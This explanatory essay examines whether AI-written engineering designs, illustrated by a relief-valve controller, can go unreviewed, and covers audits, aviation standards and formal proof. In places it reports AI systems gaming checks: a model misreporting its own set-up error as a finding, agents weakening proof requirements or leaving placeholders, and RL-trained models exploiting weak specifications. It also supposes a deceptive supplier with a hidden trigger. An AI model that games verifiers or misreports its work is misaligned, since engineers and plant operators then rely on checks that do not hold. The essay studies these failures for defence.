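The 95% confidence is hard to reach for a company that wants to stop checking. Engineers get it by examining the design and how people built it, so the company can take the shortcut only after doing much of the checking. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't yet reach that confidence for systems that contain an AI model, because nobody understands the model's inner workings well enough. An AI-written valve controller is more hopeful because the finished controller is an ordinary program, which engineers can examine like any other.

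### Why an AI designer's record may count for less

Littlewood and Strigini also considered a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If each use is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and there is no other information, then after n successes in n trials the chance that the next use succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten good designs, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of being bad. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because real projects differ from one another. An AI designer's record has further weaknesses.

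The AI model that produces the designs keeps changing. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as the best models in a test of office work, and by mid-November it was testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that produces 1,000 designs with one version before switching cannot show that the version's defect rate is below 0.3%, even if none of the designs has a defect. The company could keep using the old version, but it would give up the improvements, and the supplier might withdraw that version. The new version will probably be better on average, which is some evidence that it is reliable, but it may also make a new mistake in one type of design. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same concern about repairs to a program, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

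Another weakness is that the next design may not resemble the previous ones. A clean record with controllers for water tanks is poor evidence about a controller for a vessel in which a reaction can run away. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software or two problems are, so they don't know, for example, how much experience with automatic landing should count towards a system that flies the whole aircraft.

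A designer's record can look longer than it is when many plants use copies of one design. If 500 plants run the same controller program for a year, they provide 500 years of experience with that program but only one trial of its designer. If the plants run 500 different programs that share a timing routine, the number of independent trials is somewhere between one and 500, but nobody can say exactly what it is.

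Finally, a design with an unnoticed defect is counted as a success. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Defects in relief valves are especially easy to miss because the valves are rarely needed. Suppose 3,000 plants each run a different AI-written relief-valve controller for a year without an accident. If a plant needs its relief valve once in ten years, only about 300 of the controllers have had to act, so the rule of three supports a failure rate below 1%, rather than the 0.1% it would give for all 3,000. More generally, if only a share s of defects would have come to light by now, the limit for n designs rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s).

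### Auditing a random sample

A company that stops reviewing every design can keep its estimate of the defect rate up to date by reviewing a random sample. Reviewers miss some defects, so if they catch a share d of defective designs and find none in a sample of n, the company can be about 95% confident that the defect rate is below 3/(n × d).

If a review costs $500 and catches 60% of defects, and each defective design causes a loss of $50,000, reviewing breaks even at a defect rate of about 1.7%. To show that the rate is lower than this, reviewers must examine 300 designs (3 / (0.0167 × 0.6)) and find no defects. That audit costs $150,000, while reviewing every design would cost $5 million a year for a company that produces 10,000 designs annually.

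The break-even rate is c / (d × L), where c is the cost of a review, d is the detection rate, and L is the loss from a defective design. Putting this into the formula for the sample size gives n = 3L/c, because the detection rate cancels out. The audit therefore always costs n × c = 3L, or three times the loss from one defective design.

| Loss from one defective design | Break-even defect rate | Reviews needed, with no defects found | Cost of the audit |
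|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 60 | 300 | $150,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 1,200 | 6,000 | $3 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1.2 million | 6 million | $3 billion |

An audit is well worth its cost when mistakes are cheap and there are many designs. It is useless for the billion-dollar controller, because it would require six million designs and nobody will ever make that many. The company might be right that its designer is reliable enough, but an audit can't confirm it. Even if the company were willing to act on its best guess instead of insisting on 95% confidence, it would still need two million reviews, about a third as many.

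A good designer can also fail the audit. If the true defect rate is 0.5%, well below break-even, the reviewers have only about a 41% chance of finding nothing in 300 designs. The company could decide in advance to examine about 475 designs and allow one defect, which would support the same limit and give a good designer a better chance of passing.

The sample has to be random, and the designer must not be able to tell which designs are in it. Reviewing only the designs that look doubtful finds defects well but gives a misleading estimate for the rest. The company also has to repeat the sampling for each new model. At 10,000 designs a year and a new model every month, 300 reviews per model would cover 36% of all designs, so much of the saving disappears.

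An audit shows how common defects are, but not which of the unaudited designs have them. *Automation and Validation*, a short essay on checking AI output, points out that an AI system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users can identify the other 10%. If 1% of designs are defective and the company has audited 300 out of 10,000, about 97 of the 9,700 unaudited designs in use are defective, and nobody knows which ones. An audit also cannot measure defects that reviewers don't recognise. If no reviewer thinks of a runaway reaction, the audit will miss that hazard however large the sample is.

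### How reliable current models are

Epoch AI's test gives some idea of how far general-purpose models are from a record like this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work in November 2026. None of them, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

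*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model, and anything less means that a manager would reject the work or send it back. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the work is usable as it stands. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An engineer who saw only the conclusion would have had no reason to suspect that the set-up was at fault.

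These results do not establish a defect rate for engineering. The tasks include planning research and designing graphics, but not designing valves. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and a model that fails all 11 might still succeed at nearly a quarter of similar ones. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the complete lack of successes partly reflects which tasks were left. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

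A larger test that includes some design work gives a similar result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture and computer-aided design, with human judges comparing each AI result with a paid professional's. The best model, Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of the projects, compared with 2.5% for the best AI agent when the test first came out. Progress has been fast, and newer models have appeared since. But these tests still measure how often AI succeeds, while a company that wants to stop checking needs to know whether the failure rate is below 1.7%, or below one in a million.

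### How aviation decides when a tool can replace a check

Aviation authorities had to deal with software whose reliability they could not measure long before AI agents wrote code. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's software standard of the time, which set no numerical error rates because no available method gave results that could be trusted. The current version, DO-178C, instead lists the steps developers must take and the evidence they must keep, with more of both required for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

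Developers use many tools to carry out these steps, and DO-178C requires them to qualify some of these tools. Qualifying a tool means providing evidence that it is trustworthy. This is required only if developers use the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and people do not fully verify its output in the usual way. A companion document, DO-330, sets out what qualification involves.

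The requirements depend on the damage a tool could do. A code generator can put an error into the flight software. If that software is in the most critical class and nobody verifies the generated code, the makers must develop the generator about as rigorously as the flight software, with written requirements, tests for each requirement and records that link the two. A tool that only looks for errors can miss one but can't introduce one, so its requirements are usually much lighter. Qualification covers a stated use on a particular project, and developers have to reassess the tool when it changes.

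The rule was written for aircraft software, but it is easy to apply to the valve controller. If an AI system writes the program and engineers still do every review and test they would have done for a human programmer, they don't need evidence that the AI system is reliable. If they skip the code review because the AI system is good, it is replacing a check, and they need evidence that it is reliable enough to do so. They also need evidence for an AI reviewer that replaces a human one.

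Today's AI models seem unlikely to qualify at the strictest level, because their makers would have to write down what the model should produce for every request within its permitted use and then show that it does. For now, a company that followed the aviation rule would have to verify the model's output.

### Whether AI is like a compiler

People who want to stop reading AI-written code often compare AI systems to compilers. Programmers once wrote machine code themselves. Now they write in a language such as C, a compiler translates it into machine code, and hardly anyone reads the result. They argue that AI is the next step, and that people will describe what they want in English and have no more reason to read the C than they now have to read the machine code.

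Where safety matters most, as in aircraft software, engineers do check compiler output and sometimes read it. Aircraft developers test the compiled program against its requirements, on the kind of processor that will fly, and usually don't qualify the compiler. For the most critical software, they also have to verify any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond directly to the source code.

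In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that three years of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs had uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested had at some point silently produced wrong code from a valid program. Most programmers can live with this because they test the compiled program anyway and such bugs rarely affect ordinary code.

Even so, programmers have much better grounds for trusting a compiler than an AI designer. A compiler accepts only a fixed language with precise rules. The C program for the valve already contains the figure of 9 bar, the averaging and the response to a broken wire, so the compiler doesn't choose any of them. Someone who asks an AI system in English for "a controller that opens the valve when the pressure gets too high" leaves all three decisions to the AI, and nobody may ever learn what it decided unless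 someone reads the program.

The rules of C also define what a correct translation does, apart from some cases that the language deliberately leaves open. Yang and colleagues could therefore run the same program through several compilers and, if the results differed, know that at least one compiler was wrong. This doesn't work for requests in English, because two AI-written controllers can behave differently and both be acceptable. Comparing them would also miss a mistake they share, such as ignoring the broken wire.

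Compilers are also repeatable. The same version with the same settings normally turns the same source code into the same instructions, so programmers can reproduce bugs and rely on earlier test results. AI models usually generate text partly at random. Their operators can switch off the randomness, but a slightly different request may still produce a different program with different faults. DO-178B, the predecessor of the current aviation standard, allowed developers to qualify only tools that give the same output for the same input.

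Compilers have also had decades of use. GCC, a widely used compiler, first appeared in 1987, and programmers have since run it on an enormous amount of code. A bug in it can affect thousands of people, some of whom report it, and the fix helps everyone. A fault in one AI-written controller may affect only a single plant and go unnoticed until the operators need the valve it controls.

AI designers could build up a longer record over time if their makers replaced them less often, but an English sentence would still have no single correct translation. Someone has to state what the controller must do as exactly as a C program does, and then establish that the AI-written code does it. A company that had done both would have a better reason to leave the code unread than its designer's past success.

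## Formal proof in place of human review

Formal proof is the most thorough way to show that AI-written code meets its specification, but until recently it was one of the most expensive.

### A proof for the relief-valve controller

Suppose an AI agent writes a version of the controller that remembers its last command. On each pass through the loop it takes a reading and follows one of four rules:

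- If the reading is 0, which means that the sensor wire has broken, it commands the valve open.
- If the reading is 9 bar or more, it commands the valve open.
- If the reading is above 0 but below 8 bar, it commands the valve shut.
- If the reading is at least 8 but below 9 bar, it repeats its last command.

The last rule stops the valve from rapidly opening and shutting when the pressure hovers around the limit.

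Let r(n) be the nth reading and c(n) the command that follows it. The controller starts with the valve shut, so c(0) = shut. The specification has two requirements, which must hold for every possible sequence of readings and every n:

1. If r(n) ≥ 9 or r(n) = 0, then c(n) = open.
2. If every reading from r(1) to r(n) is above 0 and below 9, then c(n) = shut.

Requirement 2 excludes a program that always holds the valve open.

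Requirement 1 is easy to prove. If the reading is 0, the program commands the valve open under its rule for a broken wire, and if the reading is 9 or more, it does so under its rule for high pressure. Earlier readings make no difference.

Requirement 2 takes a little more work to prove because the program stores its last command. The command starts as "shut". Suppose it is still "shut" after n − 1 readings, and the next reading is above 0 and below 9. If that reading is below 8, the program commands the valve shut. If it is 8 or more, the program repeats its last command, which was "shut". In both cases the command is still "shut", so one more reading cannot break the requirement, however many came before. The timing still needs a separate argument.

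A person or an AI system writes the program, the requirements and the proof in a language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Software breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the proof kernel checks that each step follows one of a short list of logical rules. One rule allows it to conclude B from A and "if A, then B". If the program contained the typing error "greater than 9", no series of permitted steps could prove requirement 1, so the kernel would reject every attempted proof.

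A rejected proof doesn't show that the program is faulty, because the mistake may be in the proof. To show a fault, someone has to find an input that makes the program fail or prove that one exists.

### Why the author and the length don't matter

An AI agent can submit a thousand wrong proofs without doing any harm, since the kernel rejects them all. The engineer only has to trust the kernel, which is small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls for a kernel of a few thousand lines in his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* The physicist Max Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof.

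A proof's length matters little because computers check proofs quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person more than 20 working years to read at 300 lines an hour. By contrast, one of the newer kernels checks Lean's entire mathematics library, which contains more than 200,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds.

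An agent can still cheat by weakening the requirement, assuming the conclusion as an axiom or leaving a gap marked "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks all three by locking the requirement before the agent starts, allowing only approved axioms and rejecting placeholders.

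Such precautions are necessary even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, from Rocq into Lean. Their first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become just "True". The kernel would have accepted a one-step proof of each, although these proofs would have established nothing about the compiler.

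Kernels can have bugs too. In August 2026, AI agents helped expose some in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers then added four more kernels so that users can recheck a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved that the kernel's rules cannot lead to a contradiction, given standard assumptions about set theory.

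### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula published a method for running programs from strangers safely, which he called proof-carrying code. It puts the hard work on whoever supplies the program:

1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may not touch each other's memory.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
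3. The user's computer works out, from the program it received, exactly what the proof must establish.
4. The user's computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The user doesn't need to know who the supplier is. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will normally no longer be valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

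A chemical plant could buy its valve controller this way. Its engineers would write the two requirements, and any supplier could deliver a program with a proof that it meets them. The supplier could even be an AI system that the engineers suspect is deceptive, because no valid proof of requirement 1 could exist for a program with a hidden trigger that keeps the valve shut.

In 1998 Necula and Peter Lee described a compiler that produced such proofs automatically, but only for simple properties such as memory safety. One policy for such a property can serve thousands of programs, but someone has to write the valve requirements specifically for the valve. For most of the following 25 years, an expert also had to write most of the proof.

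### What proofs used to cost

The best-known example of how much work formal proof used to take is seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for each line of the program. At the same rate, a 300-line valve controller would take an expert about 150 working days.

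The rate overstates the effort a second project would have needed, because the seL4 team spent about nine of the 20 person-years on tools and methods that others could reuse. CompCert took less effort, about three person-years for its first version, but it also needed rare specialists. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

He concludes that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, especially for developers, since users often bear the cost. New requirements made proofs even less economical, because experts might have to redo much of the work.

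### AI systems that write proofs

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that language models were getting good at writing proofs, and that a nonsensical proof does no damage if the proof checker's kernel rejects it. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expected that people would eventually stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at a compiler's output. He also said that the hard part would become writing the right specification.

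De Moura's February essay describes an early success. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The theorem doesn't establish that the program compresses anything, because a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. Claude itself chose the size limit because it made the proof easier.

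The essay also suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification. People and AI can write one so simple that it is obviously right, and AI can then write a fast program and prove that the two always give the same result. For a valve controller that averages eight readings, the simple program could store all eight and add them up on every pass, while the fast one keeps a running total.

Two experts who used AI to write proofs for their own projects reported that the work took much less time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, when a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Ilya Sergey's proof about the programming language Move took 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months (Lean FRO (2026)). Both experts were judging their own projects, and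 both had to supply ideas when the AI got stuck.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT used Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system whose core has 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including building their tools. Even if both researchers worked every day, that is 204 person-days. As a rough comparison, seL4 took about 4,400 working days.

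The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 per line of code, roughly ten times as many as seL4 needed. The researchers did not have to read it because Rocq's kernel checked it. But they planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

The xv6 proof applies to the machine code running on several processor cores, while the original seL4 proof assumed a correct compiler and a single core. However, researchers later proved that seL4 prevents one program from spying on another, which the xv6 proof doesn't show.

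### Scores on benchmarks of verified code

AI has improved quickly on benchmarks. In November 2025, Tegmark reported tests in which people supplied a specification and AI wrote the program and a proof that the program met it. AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, whose tools find many proof steps automatically, but on only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

Tegmark also cited a 96% success rate on the easier task of completing proofs for existing Dafny programs. That rate counts every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model solved about 89%, up from 68% in the original study, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

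By October 2026, AI systems had solved several of the harder benchmarks. On VERINA, a set of 189 tasks in Lean, the best model in the original 2025 study had proved 4.9% at the first attempt. The system that Ganguly and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services settled all 189, either by proving the statement or by proving it false. An earlier system from the company Harmonic had proved 160 of the statements and refuted 23, so about one in eight was false, even though the people who wrote them intended them to be true statements about correct programs.

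VeriContest contains 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust. When it came out in May 2026, the best model could prove that a given program met its specification in 13.95% of cases. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from these problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

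The May score was based on a single attempt, while Claude could submit each proof up to 40 times and correct it after each rejection. The comparison therefore reflects a better method as well as a better model. Engineers would use the better method, though, and no proof needed more than seven submissions. Serbanuta and colleagues verify code for paying customers, so they may have a commercial interest in the result, but anyone can recheck the proofs with a proof-checking kernel.

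At $1.20, a proof is worth buying for far more designs than a $500 human review. If a fault costs $50,000 and a proof would catch every fault of that kind, the proof is worth buying whenever the defect rate is above about one in 42,000. This excludes the cost of writing the specification, which the benchmark supplied. In May, the best model wrote an acceptable specification from a description for only 48.31% of the problems. It completed every step, from description to proved program, for 5.29%.

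Proofs are also harder to find for code that resembles real software. Ganguly and colleagues gave their system 30 minutes to prove each of 2,000 statements about programs written in ordinary Rust, where a number can overflow or a loop might never end. It proved 52.7% of them overall, but only 31.0% of those that set out explicitly what a program requires and guarantees. An engineer approving a component would most want proofs of these statements.

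### From an application to a chip in five weeks

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, August 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt so far to do without human review of proofs. Jason Hickey, a former professor who had spent years building proof software, reports that he directed a small group of Claude agents for five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents produced application code, a compiler, a small multitasking operating system and a processor design, which he submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many people's circuits on one chip. He read none of the proofs, and no human wrote any of the circuit code.

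Hickey worked out his method on proofs in number theory, which took most of the five weeks. The agents built the compiler, operating system and chip design in the last seven days. One agent coordinated the others, which worked on mathematics, the compiler, the chip and the evidence. A second agent had to confirm each finished piece of work, and no agent could weaken a requirement to make it easier to prove.

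A kernel can't check whether a specification describes what people want, or whether they understand it correctly. Hickey treated both checks as jobs that people must keep. To settle what he wanted, he first wrote the goal in plain English. Agents searched it for contradictions and missing cases, then interviewed him and recorded his answers. He turned the answers into a full set of requirements, with tests for success, before any work began.

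The agents also wrote a simpler version of each specification, which Hickey calls a certificate, to help him read what they had proved. The kernel checked that the full specification implies the certificate, so everything in the certificate follows from what the agents proved, but the certificate may leave some of it out. For the valve, a certificate might specify only that a reading of 9.5 bar opens it. An engineer could rely on that, but wouldn't learn what happens when the wire breaks. Hickey dealt with such gaps by asking the agents questions and having the kernel check their answers.

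The proofs covered only part of the chip. The first submission had 902 flip-flops, circuit elements that each store one bit. Of these, 288 (31.9%) came from designs that the agents had produced and checked in Lean. The other 614 came from circuit code that agents had written directly. Because no public tool could bring general circuit code into Lean, other tools, based on SAT solvers, checked that later versions of the circuit matched earlier ones. These checks can't reveal a mistake that was already in the agent's original code. Hickey later submitted a revised design with 1,468 flip-flops but does not report what share of it was proved.

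In two weeks of the mathematical work, the agents' checks caught about 250 errors, such as outdated references and claims that went beyond the evidence. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof got through, as one would expect if the kernel works. The errors were in the designs and statements around the proofs, and other agents had to catch many of them.

The project needed much less reading than usual but not much less of Hickey's time. By his own count, he was present for about 37 hours over the last five days. He held 20 meetings with the agents to decide major design questions. He made irreversible decisions himself, such as submitting the chip.

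Hickey claims that at AI speed, proof becomes essential to productivity rather than overhead. His project is consistent with this but can't establish it, because he didn't have a similar group of agents build the same things without proofs. He measured the added cost of verification, but withdrew the result the same day when a second run changed it by a factor of 52. He also calls the chip design modest, and nobody can test a physical chip before the expected delivery in May 2027.

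### Designs that proof can now cover

Between September and December 2026, several teams proved properties of software that people already use, often by working on the finished machine code. The table shows some of the main results.

| Design | What the proof establishes | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert in Lean | The compiled program behaves as the C program allows | That the steps before and after the main translation are correct |
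| xv6 | The operating system never breaks its internal rules, and certain commands print only the right output | That it ever prints anything |
| 123 open-source libraries | No input up to 64 MB causes a crash or memory error in the tested functions | That the output is right |
| Signal's core encryption code | Attackers can't read or forge messages, under stated assumptions | That the rest of the app is secure |

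Wang and colleagues finished their translation of CompCert in six weeks, with one expert directing the agents. They had the original proof to follow, so their time isn't a guide to how long a new verified compiler would take. The project also shows how proofs can reduce the human review that later changes need. The researchers gave an AI model 24 hours to improve the compiler, and programs compiled with the result ran 11.7% faster than those compiled with the original CompCert. The proof still held for the improved version, so nobody had to read the changes to check the properties it covers.

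Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work on 123 libraries that avoided most of the effort of writing specifications. The libraries already had tests that feed in random data and look for crashes. Claude turned each test into the claim that no input up to 64 MB causes a crash, then tried to prove it. It also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

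The security of Signal, a messaging app, is harder to specify than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof of about 6.5 million lines that rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. People have to trust those 26,000 lines. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take about 87 hours, while the valve controller's two requirements take a minute to read. A proof can therefore greatly reduce human review without ending it.

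Other results are less complete. TensorLean, a system for verifying GPU programs, proved 83 of 149 programs correct and exposed 38 bugs (Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*). Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers everything a Linux program does from start to finish on the type of processor found in most PCs. His company believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

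Where no specification exists, an older version of the program can serve as one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents wrote faster versions of existing functions and proved that they give the same results as the originals. This method suits an engineer who wants to replace a valve controller that has worked for years, but the new controller will also reproduce any fault in the old one.

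Proof doesn't help with requirements that nobody states. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system wrote and proved programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers ran those programs on the usual tests, 44 were too slow, two used too much memory and only six passed. The specifications defined the correct answer but didn't limit how long the program could take to find it. Similarly, a valve controller could be proved to meet a specification with no time limit and still open the valve too late.

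By November 2026, Keles found it hard to deny that AI had made formal verification mainstream (*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, 2026). He still feels little confidence when he hears that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different achievements. A buyer told that a library is formally verified might assume it works correctly, when its makers have proved only that it doesn't crash.

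All these designs are software or digital circuits, which follow exact rules that people chose. An AI-designed radio chip depends on electric and magnetic fields, and a pressure vessel depends on steel, welds and chemistry. Engineers can prove theorems about the equations that describe these physical systems, but only measurements can show how well the equations fit. Some goals are also hard to state as a theorem, such as making a control panel that a tired operator can understand.

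## What a proof leaves unchecked

An engineer who receives a valve controller with a valid proof knows that the program meets its two requirements. The vessel can still burst if the requirements leave something out, if the real sensor and valve don't behave as she assumed, or if the software around the proof has a fault.

### Specifications that allow the wrong program

Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input isn't enough, since the program could still turn [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0]. The usual remedy is to require that every value occur as often in the output as in the input, which makes [1, 2, 3] the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 2].

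The two requirements for the valve controller have a similar gap. Suppose the pressure reaches 9 bar, the valve opens, and the pressure falls to 5 bar. Requirement 1 no longer applies because the reading is below 9, and Requirement 2 doesn't apply because an earlier reading reached 9. A controller that never shut the valve again would meet both requirements and let all the gas out of the vessel.

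*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can both meet it but give different outputs for the same valid input. The valve specification is weak by this definition, since one controller shuts the valve at 5 bar and the other doesn't. A specification can be weak on purpose, as when a route planner may return either of two equally short routes. A strong specification can still be wrong, since it could determine every command exactly even if someone had typed 90 bar instead of 9.

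*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a formal specification should accept exactly the results that the original plain-language request allows. But no kernel can check this, because the request isn't written in a formal language.

Mistakes of this kind also occur in systems that experts have verified. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They made one small change that disabled the mechanism for preventing a repeated request from being carried out twice, and the program still passed verification. A fault like that could cause a bank to take a customer's money twice. *DafnyCert* also cites IronSpec, a method for testing specifications, which uncovered ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug would have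 let an incorrect program pass.

### Specifications written by AI

AI systems now write many specifications, and a successful proof is poor evidence that they wrote the right one. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two AI models worked together to write specifications and proof hints for 110 Dafny programs, and 108 of the programs passed verification, after two attempts on average. Tests with known answers still exposed specifications that were too weak, including some for programs that had passed verification. For example, a specification that allows a sorting program to return an empty list doesn't imply that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3].

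The problem is worse when the program is faulty, which is when verification matters most. For *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave AI models each program and its contest problem, without revealing whether the program worked, and asked for a formal specification. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

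Some faulty programs passed because the specification was too weak to expose the fault, and others because the AI model had copied the program's behaviour into the specification. A model that saw "greater than 9" in the valve program might likewise require the valve to open only above 9 bar, and the program would then have a valid proof despite the typing error. The problem persisted even when the model first worked out the requirements without using the program. Using the formal specifications to judge whether a program was right was also less reliable than having an AI model reason about the program in ordinary language. The study used GPT-5.5 and two other models, so the newest models may do better.

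*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) finds that AI models often wrote specifications that the tool couldn't process or that weren't sufficient for a proof. These mistakes are easy to notice because the proof fails. Only a small fraction of the specifications were contradictory, a mistake that is harder to notice because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so every program would pass.

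Training can teach a model to exploit gaps in a specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, models earned a reward whenever their program passed the verifier. Some learned to return a constant that satisfied a weak specification, or to call an existing function that already contained the answer. The verifier was working correctly when it accepted these programs. The better a designer is at finding programs that meet a specification, the more likely it is to find wrong ones that the specification allows.

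Trying a specification on examples is one of the better ways to find errors in it. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), Verus-SpecGym found that this catches errors that an AI judge misses when it only reads the specification. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri suggests that people start with the points where a request is most likely to be ambiguous, and write full specifications only where they need more reliability. For the valve, asking what should happen after the pressure falls again would have revealed the missing requirement.

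### A sensor stuck at 5 bar

The proof of the valve controller covers every possible sequence of sensor readings, but it doesn't check that those readings match the real pressure. If the sensor sticks at 5 bar while the real pressure climbs to 13, the program keeps the valve shut, and the vessel may burst. Requirement 2 forbids the program to open the valve in this case, because every reading so far has been above 0 and below 9. A controller that detected the stuck sensor and opened the valve would violate the specification.

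To prove something about the vessel, engineers need a model of the world, a mathematical description of how the sensor, the valve and the gas behave. Suppose they assume that the sensor is accurate, that the valve opens within 300 ms of the command and then stops the pressure from rising, and that the pressure never climbs faster than k bar per second. The software has 100 ms to respond, so the pressure can rise for 0.4 seconds after it reaches 9 bar, and the peak is at most

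9 + 0.4k.

The pressure stays within the vessel's 12 bar rating if k is at most 7.5 bar per second. So the engineers can prove that the vessel is safe for every reaction up to that rate without knowing anything else about the chemistry. But they can't prove that the reaction in the vessel will stay within that limit.

Better equipment can make the assumptions less demanding. Suppose the vessel has three sensors and the controller uses the middle reading. If at most one sensor is faulty, the middle reading stays within the range of the two good readings, whatever the faulty sensor reports. The proof then has to assume only that at least two sensors work, although sludge in a shared pipe could still disable all three.

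### Faults in the software around a proof

A proof about a program usually assumes that the software around it works. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three verified systems, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted their finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the "shim layer", a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the rest of the computer. Fonseca's team spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate, and found none.

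In the valve controller, the shim layer would include the code that turns the sensor's electrical signal into a number. If that code reported the pressure in the wrong units, a proof of the program would not catch the error. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, recommends testing specifications and feeding the interfaces many unusual inputs.

The verified compiler CompCert shows a similar pattern. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with random programs, CompCert at first produced some wrong code too. The faults were in an early stage that its proof didn't yet cover. Its main developer then extended the proof, partly because of these reports. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler in the study in which the testers could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of computer time spent testing it.

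The same tests exposed a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. Some instructions have only 16 bits for a number, but the model set no limit on the number's size, as *DafnyCert* also notes. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction with a number too large to fit, and its proof would still hold. The next program in the chain rejected such instructions, so the mistake did no damage.

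These studies suggest that proof greatly reduces faults in the parts it covers, but they don't show that it is the best use of money. Jones (2017) objected in the mailing-list discussion that a fair comparison would give other checking methods the same resources and measure which method produced the most reliable software. AI has since made proof much cheaper, so proof is now more likely to do well in such a comparison.

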